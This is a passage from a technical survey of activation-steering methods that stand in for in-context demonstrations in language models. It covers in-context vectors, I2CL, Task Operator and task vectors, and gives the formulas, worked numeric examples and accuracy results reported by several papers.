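An ICV starts from pairs of texts that differ in the property the user wants, such as a rude sentence and a polite version of it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, set out the algorithm for a later application. The model reads each text separately, and the method records the last token's hidden state at every layer. Laid end to end, the states for a text $x$ form one long vector $s(x)$, with as many numbers as the model has layers times the width of its residual stream. If $x_i^+$ is the polite text of pair $i$ and $x_i^-$ the rude one, the ICV for $m$ pairs is

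$$h_{\text{icv}} = \arg\max_{\|h\|=1}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(h^\top\big(s(x_i^+) - s(x_i^-)\big)\Big)^2$$

This is the first principal direction of the differences, the unit vector that maximizes the sum of their squared projections. Unlike ordinary principal component analysis, the formula does not subtract the mean difference first. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the formula gives (1, 0), the direction they share. Subtracting the mean, (3, 0), would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the principal direction would be (0, 1), along which the pairs differ.

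Because of the square, $-h_{\text{icv}}$ fits the pairs exactly as well as $h_{\text{icv}}$, and using the wrong sign would make the model ruder. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, projects the positive and negative texts onto the direction and reverses it if the negative texts have the higher average projection.

When a new query arrives, the method adds the ICV to the state $h_t$ of every token $t$, at all layers, and then restores the state's original length:

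$$\tilde h_t = \big(h_t + \alpha\, h_{\text{icv}}\big)\cdot\frac{\|h_t\|}{\|h_t + \alpha\, h_{\text{icv}}\|}$$

The strength $\alpha$ is the only setting. Since the direction covers all the layers at once, the paired texts determine how much of the shift each layer receives. Rescaling the state to its original length keeps later layers from receiving unusually large activations, but it also weakens what the state already contained. For example, adding twice the direction (1, 0) to a state of (3, 4), which has length 5, gives (5, 4), which has length 6.4. Rescaling this to length 5 gives about (3.9, 3.1), so the second coordinate shrinks by more than a fifth although the ICV has no component there. Adding and rescaling at each layer and token also delays the output. Woo and colleagues measured a delay before the first output token of 1.45 to 1.47 times the zero-shot delay.

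Adding the vectors at every layer seems necessary for this method. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) added ICVs at only one, two or four layers in the middle of the network, and the ICVs steered the model less effectively in each case.

### Rewriting tasks and classification

The 2023 paper used ICVs to change how a model writes, for instance by removing toxic language or changing the style or formatting of a text. Its prompts ended in "Paraphrase:", so the model already had an instruction to reword the sentence and the vector only had to determine how. Later applications kept to properties with an obvious opposite. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) paired accurate image captions with versions that described things not in the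 picture. In the work on reasoning, Liu and colleagues paired a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning with one asking for a direct answer. They found it hard to identify the best vector strength for each problem, so they generated answers at 20 strengths and took a majority vote or let a second model choose.

Classification has no such opposite, because a label like "positive" answers a film review rather than improving on it. To include ICVs in their comparison, Li and colleagues treated each demonstration's input as the negative text and its label as the positive one. The difference between a whole review and the word "positive" reflects length, topic and style as well as the task. Li and colleagues also searched by hand for the best strength on each task. It was 0.02 on six of the nine tasks but only 0.0001 on AGNews, where the model sorts news stories by topic. At that strength the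 vector can hardly have had any effect. Average accuracy with ICVs was 64.4%, compared with 58.1% for the query alone.

When Woo and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12 classification tasks with three newer models, ICVs changed the average score by at most one percentage point in either direction. This is weak evidence against ICVs on the tasks they were designed for, but it is discouraging for their use as a replacement for ordinary few-shot prompts.

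Brumley and colleagues' experiments show that an ICV's accuracy can depend heavily on the negative text. They first extracted an ICV for capitalising words from pairs in the original format, with the plain word as the negative text and the capitalised word as the positive one. Llama 2-Chat 7B got 25.9% of words right with this vector, compared with 28.8% without it. They then put the same question in both texts of a pair and varied only the answer, using a random string in the negative text and the capitalised word in the positive one. Accuracy rose to 66.5%. The function vector for the task reached 97.1%, and function vectors also scored higher than ICVs on the other three word-level tasks.

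On rewriting, however, ICVs did better than function vectors. An ICV built from question-and-answer pairs raised the share of responses with positive sentiment from 24% to 87%, while a function vector lowered it to 15%. But the ICV also made the output much more repetitive, and these percentages exclude responses too garbled to grade. Brumley and colleagues suspect that a few attention heads handle a precise task such as naming a capital, which suits function vectors, whereas a change of tone involves more of the network. An ICV is a single direction through all the layers, so it can capture a change of tone but is unlikely to isolate the mechanism for a precise task.

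### Averaging demonstrations one at a time

I2CL does not need contrasting examples. Li and colleagues designed it for text classification, in which the model chooses the most probable label from a fixed list. Their main experiments used Llama 2 7B and five demonstrations per class, except on a 14-class task, where GPU memory limited them to one.

The model processes each demonstration by itself, as in "Review: … Sentiment: positive". At the demonstration's last token, I2CL records the attention output $a_{i,l}$ and the MLP output $m_{i,l}$ of every layer $l$. It then averages each over the $N$ demonstrations to get the context vectors:

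$$\bar a_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,l}, \qquad \bar m_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_{i,l}$$

The order of the demonstrations cannot affect the result, because each one is processed in a separate prompt and the resulting vectors are averaged. In ordinary few-shot prompting, order can matter a good deal.

The disadvantage is that the model never compares demonstrations. Task vectors and function vectors come from prompts with several input-output pairs, so the model can use later pairs to narrow down what the earlier ones have in common. Each I2CL recording reflects a single pair. This may be enough for sentiment classification, where one labelled review shows the format and the kind of answer, but a rule that becomes apparent only across several examples would be much harder to capture.

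For a new query, I2CL changes the residual-stream update at every layer $l$ and token position $t$ to

$$r_l^t = r_{l-1}^t + \big(\lambda_l^a\,\bar a_l + \beta_l^a\, a_l^t\big) + \big(\lambda_l^m\,\bar m_l + \beta_l^m\, m_l^t\big)$$

Each $\lambda$ controls how much of a context vector to add, and each $\beta$ rescales what the model computes for the query. Setting every $\lambda$ to 0 and every $\beta$ to 1 gives the ordinary zero-shot model. Each layer has four coefficients, for a total of 128 in Llama 2 7B, and the same coefficients apply at every token position.

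### One layer with numbers

As a made-up example, suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates and the context vectors at some layer are $\bar a = (3, 1)$ and $\bar m = (1, 4)$. The coefficients are $\lambda^a = 0.2$, $\beta^a = 1.1$, $\lambda^m = -0.3$ and $\beta^m = 0.8$.

| Quantity | Ordinary run | With I2CL |
|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the layer | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Attention output for the query | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
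| Added after attention | (1, −1) | 0.2 × (3, 1) + 1.1 × (1, −1) = (1.7, −0.9) |
| Stream entering the MLP | (3, 0) | (3.7, 0.1) |
| MLP output for the query | (0.6, 1.8) | (0.5, 2.0) |
| Added after the MLP | (0.6, 1.8) | −0.3 × (1, 4) + 0.8 × (0.5, 2.0) = (0.1, 0.4) |
| Stream leaving the layer | (3.6, 1.8) | (3.8, 0.5) |

The MLP's own output differs between the two runs because the MLP works on a stream that I2CL has already altered. The context vector $\bar m$ lies mostly along the second coordinate, and the negative $\lambda^m$ subtracts 1.2 there. Together with the reduced $\beta^m$, this leaves the second coordinate at 0.5, compared with 1.8 in the ordinary run. A negative $\lambda$ thus removes some of what the demonstrations typically add to the stream. The fitted coefficients fluctuated between layers, and some were negative, although Li and colleagues had expected the context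 vectors to be added gradually from layer to layer.

Subtracting the ordinary attention output shows what I2CL has changed at that step:

$$\lambda^a\,\bar a + (\beta^a - 1)\,a^t$$

In the example this is (0.6, 0.2) + (0.1, −0.1) = (0.7, 0.1). Only the second term depends on the query, through $a^t$, so I2CL already contains a simple input-dependent intervention. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* notes that real demonstrations also both rescale a head's output and add to it. I2CL can imitate this only roughly, because all the heads in a layer share one $\beta^a$.

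### Fitting the coefficients

Li and colleagues set the coefficients by gradient descent, a step they call calibration. The model's weights and the context vectors stay fixed. Each $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and each $\beta$ at 1, so the first version of the model is close to the ordinary one with a little of the context vectors mixed in. Calibration then minimises the loss on the labels of the same demonstrations that supplied the context vectors:

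$$\mathcal L(c) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P\big(y_i \mid x_i;\ v, c\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a demonstration's input, $y_i$ its label, $v$ the set of context vectors and $c$ the set of coefficients. The model receives each input without other demonstrations, as at test time. Calibration runs for 100 passes over the demonstrations and takes one to two minutes on one A100 GPU. The settings were the same for all tasks and models, so I2CL needs no hand-tuned strength. One calibration per task is enough, even if the user later changes the demonstrations.

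With two classes and five demonstrations per class, calibration fits 128 numbers to ten examples. Each example has also contributed a tenth of the average from which the model is now supposed to predict its label. Overfitting is an obvious danger, and the method counters it with random noise. During calibration, it disturbs the stream $o$ twice in every layer, after the attention step and again after the MLP step:

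$$o \leftarrow o + \gamma\,\|o\|\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

The noise forces the coefficients to work for activations somewhat different from those of the demonstrations. Even at the default of $\gamma = 0.001$, each disturbance moves the stream by roughly 6% of the stream's length, because $\eta$ has a random entry for each of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama 2 7B and so has a length of about 64.

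### Taking I2CL apart

Li and colleagues tested variants of I2CL on all nine tasks with Llama 2 7B. The query alone averaged 58.1% and the full method 75.1%, a gain of 17.0 points. The last column of the table gives the share of that gain each variant retained.

| Variant | Accuracy | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs only | 67.0% | 52% |
| MLP outputs only | 70.3% | 71% |
| Hidden states instead of both | 56.8% | below zero-shot |
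| First third of the layers only | 58.2% | 0% |
| Middle third only | 64.1% | 35% |
| Last third only | 64.0% | 35% |
| One random token position | 59.9% | 10% |
| First position only | 62.1% | 24% |
| Last position only | 66.8% | 51% |
| No noise during calibration | 72.2% | 83% |
| Ten times the noise | 40.5% | below zero-shot |
| Addition only ($\beta = 1$, $\lambda > 0$) | 63.6% | 32% |
| Weights that sum to one, times a common scale | 71.4% | 78% |

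The separate gains from attention and MLP outputs add up to more than the gain from using both, so their effects partly overlap. Li and colleagues suggest that MLP outputs do better than attention outputs because they also bring in information stored in the MLP's weights. Hidden states fail altogether, even though Hendel and colleagues' task vector is a single hidden state. Because a hidden state is a running sum, adding one at every layer repeatedly adds the first layer's contribution to the residual stream, and Li and colleagues think this accumulation makes the coefficients hard to fit.

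Layers show the opposite pattern. The gains from changing each third of the network separately add up to only 70% of the full gain, and the first third contributes nothing by itself. Early changes evidently help only in combination with later ones. Part of the loss may also arise because a variant confined to a third of the layers has only a third as many coefficients to fit.

The position results do not have this problem, because all positions share the same coefficients and the number of coefficients stays the same. Changing only the last token gives half the gain. The other half must come from changing the earlier words of the query, which the last token then attends to. Hendel and colleagues got most of the few-shot accuracy from one position, but their queries were usually a single word or a short list. In classification, the query is a sentence or more, and the model has to identify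 which parts matter for the label.

A moderate amount of noise helps during calibration. Without it, I2CL loses about 3 points, which suggests mild overfitting. At $\gamma = 0.01$, each noise vector is about 64% as long as the residual stream vector it is added to, and noise is added twice in each of 32 layers. It is not surprising that calibration then does more harm than good.

The most informative variant of I2CL can only add context vectors, because $\beta$ is fixed at 1 and $\lambda$ is kept positive. It still uses all the context vectors and fits a separate strength for each, but two-thirds of the gain disappears. Its 63.6% is close to the 64.4% that the ICV reached with one strength setting, so a better choice of vectors and individually fitted strengths did not help when the method could only add. Most of I2CL's advantage appears once it can also rescale the query's own activations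 and subtract context vectors. The experiment removed both abilities together, so it does not show which matters more.

### How much of the gain is fine-tuning

I2CL stores the demonstrations' activations and also learns from their labels by gradient descent, as fine-tuning does. Li and colleagues compare it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. On the same few examples, LoRA trained 4.2 million parameters and reached a slightly lower average accuracy than I2CL, which trained 128.

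Several results are hard to explain if I2CL only reproduces the effect of the demonstrations. One of the nine tasks, Subj, asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective. Demonstrations in the prompt raise Llama 2 7B's accuracy on it only from 51.4% to 52.6%, but I2CL raises it to 73.8%. Reproducing the demonstrations' effect would give only about 53%, so the other 21 points must have another source, and calibration is the only step that uses the labels as a training signal.

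Li and colleagues also applied I2CL with the demonstrations left in the prompt, refitting the coefficients with them present. Average accuracy on eight tasks rose from 75.2% with ordinary few-shot prompting to 82.0%, and accuracy on Subj rose from 52.6% to 89.8%. These gains are further evidence that the context vectors do more than stand in for the examples, since they would otherwise have been redundant.

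"Implicit In-context Learning" also tests I2CL on a made-up task whose answers the model could not have learned in pretraining. Random strings had the label A, random special characters B, and random numbers C. Accuracy was 32.6% with the query alone (about chance), 66.2% with few-shot prompting and 86.5% with I2CL. The context vectors are the same for every query, so they cannot by themselves indicate whether the query is a number or a string. That information must come from the query's own activations, and the fitted coefficients must be helping the later layers turn it into the right letter. This is consistent with the finding that correct labels matter greatly in calibration but hardly at all when I2CL extracts the context vectors.

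The context vectors do matter, though. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random noise and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 34.6%, far below zero-shot. Calibration could in principle have ignored the noise by setting every $\lambda$ to 0, so this drop suggests that the fit depends on a sensible starting point, which real context vectors provide. The paper lacks an obvious control, fitting the $\beta$ coefficients with no context vector, so it is unclear how much of the 17 points would remain with scaling alone.

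Besides the effect of training on labels, adding a vector may fall short because the vector is the same for every query. Woo and colleagues fit a linear map to the demonstrations' effect without gradient descent on the labels. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 73.5% over 12 classification tasks when given only the query. It scored 72.8% with a version of their method that could only add one fixed vector per layer, and 80.6% with only the query-dependent part, practically the same as with both. The comparison with I2CL is loose, because their map uses a full matrix per layer and is far more flexible than I2CL's single factor. Still, the result shows that an intervention that varies with the query can help a great deal even when it is fit to the demonstrations' own effect. I2CL's rescaling probably helps both by making the change depend on the query and by providing parameters for calibration to train.

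## Why a fixed vector cannot reproduce every demonstrated task

A fixed vector can exactly reproduce the demonstrations' effect only if they change the model's activations in the same way for every query. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* derives a short formula that shows when this happens in a single attention head. The formula is the basis for Task Operator, a method that makes the change depend on the query.

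### What demonstrations do to one attention head

The formula restates the split of a head's attention between demonstrations and query described earlier:

$$u = w\,u' + b, \qquad w = \frac{Z'}{Z}, \qquad b = \sum_{i\in\mathcal C}\frac{e^{s_i}}{Z}\,v_i$$

Here $u$ is the head's output at the last token, and $u'$ is what it would output with the demonstrations $\mathcal C$ masked. Position $i$ has value $v_i$ and an unnormalised weight $e^{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the match between its key and the head's query. $Z$ is the sum of these weights over all positions, and $Z'$ is the sum over positions outside the demonstrations. So $w$ is the share of attention on tokens outside the demonstrations, and $b$ is what the head reads from the demonstrations.

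Unlike the earlier comparison with a zero-shot run, the formula is exact in every layer, because $u'$ comes from the few-shot run itself. The mask hides the demonstrations from this one head, while the query's tokens keep whatever they picked up from the demonstrations in earlier layers. In a run without demonstrations the head produces a somewhat different output, $u_0$. Woo and colleagues split the full difference between the two runs into three terms, which in the same notation are

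$$u - u_0 = b - (1-w)\,u_0 + w\,(u' - u_0)$$

The first term is the information the head gets from the demonstrations, and the second is the resulting reduction in its attention to the query. The third comes from how the demonstrations changed the representations of the query tokens.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens: one demonstration token with value (0, 4), the word to translate, and an arrow with value (0, 0). The word is either "cheese", with value (4, 0), or "bread", with value (0, 2). The word and the arrow each have an unnormalised weight of 1. If the demonstration token has an unnormalised weight of 2, then $Z = 4$, $Z' = 2$ and $w = 0.5$. For "cheese", $u'$ is the average of (4, 0) and (0, 0), or (2, 0), and $b$ is half of (0, 4), or (0, 2). The output is 0.5 × (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2).

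| Word | Weight of demonstration token | $w$ | $u'$ | $b$ | $u$ | Shift $u - u'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheese | 2 | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| bread | 2 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2.5) | (0, 1.5) |
| bread | 6 | 0.25 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3.25) | (0, 2.25) |

In the last row, "bread" has also changed the head's query vector, which now matches the demonstration's key better, so both $w$ and $b$ change. But the shift already differs between the first two rows, where $w$ and $b$ are the same. The vector that would have to be added is

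$$w\,u' + b - u' = b - (1-w)\,u'$$

A fixed vector is exact only if this whole expression is the same for every query. That could happen in a head that is unaffected by the word to be translated and always retrieves the same information from the demonstrations. Otherwise, the changes in $w$, $b$ and $u'$ would have to cancel.

*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* measured how much $w$ and $b$ vary across 32 queries with the same demonstrations, at every layer, head and token position, using four models and three tasks. On average, the standard deviation of $w$ was below a tenth of its mean at 80.7% of these sites. The direction of $b$ was nearly constant at 92.1% of them, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9. This suggests that most of the variation in the shift comes from $u'$. Task Operator therefore stores averages of $w$ and $b$ and applies them to whatever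 the head computes for the new query.

These figures probably make the demonstrations' effect look steadier than it is. If $w$ falls from 0.98 to 0.96, it barely changes, but the attention on the demonstrations doubles. The percentages also count every site equally, including the many that barely affect the answer. On a task that removes repeated letters from a list, averaging over 32 queries instead of 8 raised Task Operator's accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B from 19.5% to 28.1%, while the stability figures stayed almost the same. A few important sites were apparently still poorly estimated.

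### A task vector as a single demonstration

A fixed vector that doesn't match every head can still lead to the right answer, because later layers combine it with the query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* looks for tasks on which a single vector must fail even so. It conjectures that an injected task vector works like one demonstration formed from a weighted sum of the original demonstrations.

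The theory concerns small transformers with linear attention, which use the products of keys and query vectors directly, without a softmax. Each prompt has its own hidden matrix $W$, and its demonstrations are pairs of vectors $x_i$ and $y_i = W x_i$. For normally distributed inputs, the best single layer predicts

$$\hat y \propto \Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)\,x$$

Each demonstration contributes its output $y_i$ in proportion to how well its input $x_i$ matches the query $x$. With enough varied demonstrations, the matrix in brackets approaches a multiple of $W$.

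When an arrow separates each $x_i$ from its $y_i$, the analysis finds solutions in which the first layer does two things. It joins each input to its output, and it writes weighted sums of the inputs and outputs into the arrows. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and outputs as columns and $\beta$ holds the weights, the last arrow contains multiples of $X\beta$ and $Y\beta$. In a prompt without demonstrations, this injected state is the only pair the next layer has to work with, so its estimate of the matrix is

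$$W' = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

This is a column vector times a row vector, so its rank is one. Every prediction lies along $Y\beta$, so the query can change only the prediction's length and sign.

Blending demonstrations into one can lose track of which output belongs to which input. Suppose a task swaps two coordinates, with demonstrations (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). Summing $y_i x_i^\top$ over both gives the swap matrix, which is correct for any input. An equal blend of the demonstrations has input (1, 1) and output (1, 1), and the resulting matrix sends both queries to (1, 1), which points halfway between the two possible answers.

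No choice of weights fixes this in general. Suppose a rank-one matrix satisfies $W'x = y$ and $W'y = x$. All its outputs lie on one line, so $y = kx$ for some number $k$. Then $x = W'y = kW'x = ky = k^2x$, so $k$ is 1 or −1. A rank-one predictor can therefore swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites.

To test this in a language model, the researchers mixed tasks with their inverses. In the case-swapping task, "a" becomes "A" but "B" becomes "b". Llama 7B had ten demonstrations, either in the prompt or compressed into a task vector:

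| Task | Vector, forwards | Vector, backwards | Vector, both mixed | Demonstrations, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |

Case swapping provides the clearest evidence. The vector works when all inputs need the same case change. When the task mixes both directions, the model performs perfectly with demonstrations, but its accuracy with the vector is little better than 50%. It still produces the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. The evidence from translation is weaker because few-shot prompting also does badly on the mixed task. On antonyms, the model scores 73% with the vector and 83% with demonstrations. The theory would allow this better result if the model represents antonyms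 as opposites.

The theorem does not apply directly to a model like Llama. It assumes linear attention, no MLPs, linear tasks and weights that handle inputs, outputs and positions separately. It also identifies solutions at which the gradient of the training loss can be made arbitrarily small, but does not prove that training reaches them. The small models trained for the paper did end up with weights of the predicted form. Taken literally, the rank-one limit would rule out even one-way translation, because predictions that all lie on one line cannot yield hundreds of different French words. Task vectors succeed there because the pretrained layers already encode the translations and the vector only has to select the task.

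The conjecture is more convincing as a limit on how much information a vector can carry. In Llama 13B, a task vector from ten demonstrations scored 73.5% on translation, 85.2% on grammar and 50.7% on the mixed, two-way tasks. A prompt with one real demonstration scored 57.8%, 56.2% and 44.8%, respectively. The vector is better than a typical demonstration, presumably because it averages several, but both do worst on the two-way tasks. With four real demonstrations, accuracy on those tasks rose to 67.2%.

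If one vector is equivalent to one demonstration, injecting several should help. With four demonstrations in the prompt, injecting a different vector at each arrow gave 72.5% accuracy on the mixed tasks, compared with 70.4% for injecting a vector only at the last arrow. The gain is small, and the method puts the demonstrations back into the prompt.

### Making one token do the work of two

The rank-one argument is about what a vector can express, while Zhu and Zhu's theorem on replacing a prompt token covers only what a single attention head reads. The theorem's construction shows why the match fails when the state at the attending position varies.

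Let the existing token have unnormalised weight $a_t$ and value $v_t$, and the prompt token $a_p$ and $v_p$. The head's output stays the same without the prompt token if the existing token receives the weight and the average value of both:

$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

In the "cheese" example, the word's weight must rise from 1 to 3 and its value must change from (4, 0) to (4/3, 8/3). The head then outputs [3 × (4/3, 8/3) + (0, 0)] / 4 = (1, 2), the same as with the demonstration present.

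If $h_t$ and $h_p$ are the two tokens' representations, the shift that achieves this is

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z$$

The first part moves the token's value to the weighted average. The head's value matrix maps the direction $z$ to zero, so adding $z$ changes the token's key but not its value. The number $c$ sets the token's new weight. Such a direction is normally easy to find, because a value matrix typically maps thousands of dimensions to about a hundred and therefore has a large null space.

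Both $c$ and the ratio of $a_p$ to $a_t$ depend on the query vector of the attending position. Suppose a different query vector raises the demonstration token's weight from 2 to 6 and leaves everything else the same. With the demonstration present, the head would output (0.5, 3). The altered token still has the value (4/3, 8/3), which mixes word and demonstration in the ratio 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 6. Even if the altered token's weight rose to the correct total of 7, the head would output about (1.2, 2.3).

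Zhu and Zhu show that the match still holds after any change to the query vector at right angles to two directions: the difference between the two tokens' original keys, and the change that $r$ makes to the existing token's key. In a head with 128-number keys, a common size, this leaves at least 126 directions in which the query vector can change without breaking the match. Each additional prompt token can add another direction to avoid. After 127 prompt tokens with sufficiently different keys, there may be no free direction left, and a few sentence-length demonstrations contain more tokens than that. One shift can still match a long prompt exactly for a given query vector, but not for nearby ones.

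Measurements on the open model OLMo 3 7B agreed with the theory. Across 100 examples, as the researchers added prompt tokens or altered more of the existing ones, the number of free directions fell and the errors in the head's output tended to grow. With four prompt tokens, the error was very small while the query vector stayed within the matching set and increased as the vector moved away from it. These tests used the model's real attention computation, including the normalisation and positional encoding that the proofs leave out.

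Replacing demonstrations is harder than the theorem's setting. Switching the word from "cheese" to "bread" changes $h_t$, so a shift built for one word does not fit the other. All the heads in a layer also take the same altered token as input, and Zhu and Zhu note that there may be no single shift that suits every head. Changes in one layer then alter the states that later layers' shifts would depend on.

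### Removing the scaling or the bias

If the shift depends on the query through $w\,u'$, then removing the scaling and keeping only a fixed bias should reduce accuracy. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* tested this in Qwen3 4B. The interventions applied only at the template positions, the tokens such as "Input:" and "Output:" that are the same for every query. The bias-only version set $w$ to 1 and refit $b$ as the average of $u - u'$, the best fixed shift in the least-squares sense. The scaling-only version set $b$ to zero and refit $w$ by regression.

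| Task | Query alone | Scaling only | Bias only | Both | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Singular to plural | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.5% | 79.8% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 23.6% | 31.4% | 10.2% | 47.2% | 55.8% |

On the two lexical tasks, neither scaling nor a fixed bias works alone, but together they come within about two points of few-shot prompting. The maths prompts already include an instruction to reason step by step, which roughly indicates what to do. With that guidance, scaling alone helps, while a fixed bias cuts the zero-shot score by more than half.

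Attention-Patching, the linear map from Woo and colleagues, has a matrix and a bias for each layer, and its results followed a different pattern. In the classification tests with Llama 3.2 3B described earlier, the matrix alone did about as well as the two together and slightly better than the demonstrations, while the bias alone fell just short of the zero-shot score. A fixed shift did not improve on the zero-shot average in either study, although the raw scores make their results on bias look further apart. In Woo and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average by less than a point, perhaps because their method tunes the strength of the intervention on held-out examples. The bias-only and zero-shot scores are equal to the decimal on three tasks, including sorting news stories by topic, as one would expect if the tuning had reduced the vector's strength to almost zero.

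The main disagreement is about the part that depends on the query, which is useless alone on the lexical tasks in Qwen3 4B but almost sufficient in Llama 3.2 3B. The two methods compute this part differently. Task Operator has one scaling factor per head at each site, which can only strengthen or weaken the information that the head has taken from the query. If the query is a single English word, rescaling cannot indicate that the answer should be in French. Attention-Patching instead multiplies the outputs of all the heads in a layer by a new matrix, with about 9.4 million entries per layer in Llama 3.2 3B. This matrix can turn information about the query into directions that the heads did not produce. It can also imitate a bias if some part of its input hardly varies between queries.

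Woo and colleagues tested how much of this flexibility the method uses by keeping only the strongest directions of each matrix. With no directions kept and only the bias from the joint fit, average accuracy was 73.0%. Restoring the directions raised it to 80.7% and made the correction less like the best fixed vector, lowering their cosine similarity from 0.64 to 0.44. The tasks also differ, because a classifier chooses from a short list of labels. A model that has learned nothing from the demonstrations still gets most classification answers right, but it gets none right on the lexical tasks.

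### Why task vectors still work on single words

Fixed vectors can perform lexical tasks with some success, despite the bias-only scores of 0%. In the same model, an ordinary task vector scored 43.8% on English to French and 49.2% on plurals. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 53.1% and 75.0% on these tasks, compared with 71.1% and 82.8% for eight demonstrations.

The difference probably arises because Hendel and colleagues' method overwrites the model's own state at the arrow, while the bias-only version of Task Operator leaves each head's zero-shot output $u_0$ unscaled. Overwriting is equivalent to scaling the old state by zero and then adding a bias. Scaling multiplies the mismatch between $u_0$ and $u'$ by $w$, so at a head with $w = 0.2$ only a fifth of the error remains. Without scaling, the whole error passes to the next layer, where the method intervenes again.

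Addition alone can still work in some models. Function vectors, which are added without scaling, scored 0% on English to French in Qwen3 4B but 64.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, where they beat the task vector. The ablation covers only Qwen3 4B, so its result may not hold for models in which adding a vector works better.

Lexical tasks also require little of the vector. The arrow is the same token in every prompt, and later layers get the input word from its own position, so the arrow can need much the same state for "cheese" and "bread". *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* supports this account by comparing positions. Restricting the full method to template tokens left its English-to-French score unchanged at 67.2%, but reduced its accuracy at reversing a list of letters from 39.1% to 7.8%. Reversal also requires the model to treat the letters themselves differently and produce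 a different letter at each step of the answer, so a vector at the arrow can reproduce only a small part of what the demonstrations change.

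## Methods that train the vector or make it depend on the query

Reversing a list requires a different change at each letter, which a single stored vector cannot provide. Some later methods train one vector to use for every query, which can produce a better vector but does not remove this limit. Others compute the change from the query, and several of these alter the model's attention computation instead of adding a stored vector.

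The methods also differ in their training targets. Some fit their parameters to the correct answers, as I2CL's calibration does. Others fit them to what the model computes when the demonstrations are in the prompt, so they are unlikely to do much better than few-shot prompting.

### Training a fixed vector

The most direct approach does without the demonstrations' activations altogether. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, treat the vector $\theta$ as a set of free parameters. They add it to the last token's hidden state at one layer of a frozen model and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

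$$-\log p(y \mid x;\ \theta)$$

Here $x$ is a query without demonstrations and $y$ is its correct answer. If the answer has several tokens, the loss averages their log-probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector has 4,096 trainable parameters. It goes into the model exactly as an extracted task vector would, but training it is a very small form of fine-tuning, and Yang, Cho and colleagues compare it with other forms. On film-review sentiment it reached 92.9%, compared with 91.6% for a LoRA update with twice as many parameters.

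One can train a separate vector for each of several layers and positions. Like I2CL, trained vectors can also raise accuracy when the demonstrations are still in the prompt, which extracted vectors did not do in the same tests.

Trained vectors keep some of their effect even in late layers, where task vectors and function vectors fail. Extraction now seems to be part of the reason for that failure, in addition to the earlier explanation that too few layers remain to combine the vector with the query. A state recorded partway through a few-shot run still needs further processing, whereas training can find a vector already close to the form the output requires. Consistent with this, Yang, Cho and colleagues found that later layers rotate a vector inserted early towards the directions of relevant answer tokens, but mostly just change the length of one inserted late.

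They describe this processing as largely linear. If the linear map were the same for every query, the vector would shift each answer's score by a fixed amount. That could favour capital cities as a group, but it could not favour Damascus for Syria and Pretoria for South Africa. For tasks like this, the choice must come from the model's own processing of the query or from the nonlinear part of the effect.

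### Training the weights of attention heads

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, keep the demonstrations' activations and train only the way they combine. Where a function vector gives a few selected heads equal weight, the learnable task vector uses every head with a trained weight $\omega_{\ell j}$ and forms a separate vector for each layer $\ell$ from that layer's own heads:

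$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is a head's average output, as before. During training, the frozen model processes prompts with shuffled demonstrations while the method adds $v_\ell$ at every layer. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to make the correct answer more likely. GPT-J needs only 448 weights, one per head, but Saglam and colleagues used 10,000 samples per task, far more labelled data than someone with ten examples has. They trained for about 120,000 steps of 256 prompts each, or some 31 million prompts counting repeats.

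Training the vector on shuffled demonstrations has the same drawback as ranking heads with them, because the prompt already shows the format and the possible labels. On sentiment analysis, adding the vector to a five-shot prompt raised GPT-J's accuracy from 74.6% to 94.5%, but with the query alone, accuracy with the vector was only 10.9%. The vector apparently helps the model choose between labels that the prompt supplies, but provides very little information about which labels to use.

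The trained weights lie between −3 and 3 and show no visible pattern across heads. They start from random values and nothing in the training keeps them small, so quite different sets of weights may work equally well. Treating a head's weight as a measure of its importance would therefore be risky.

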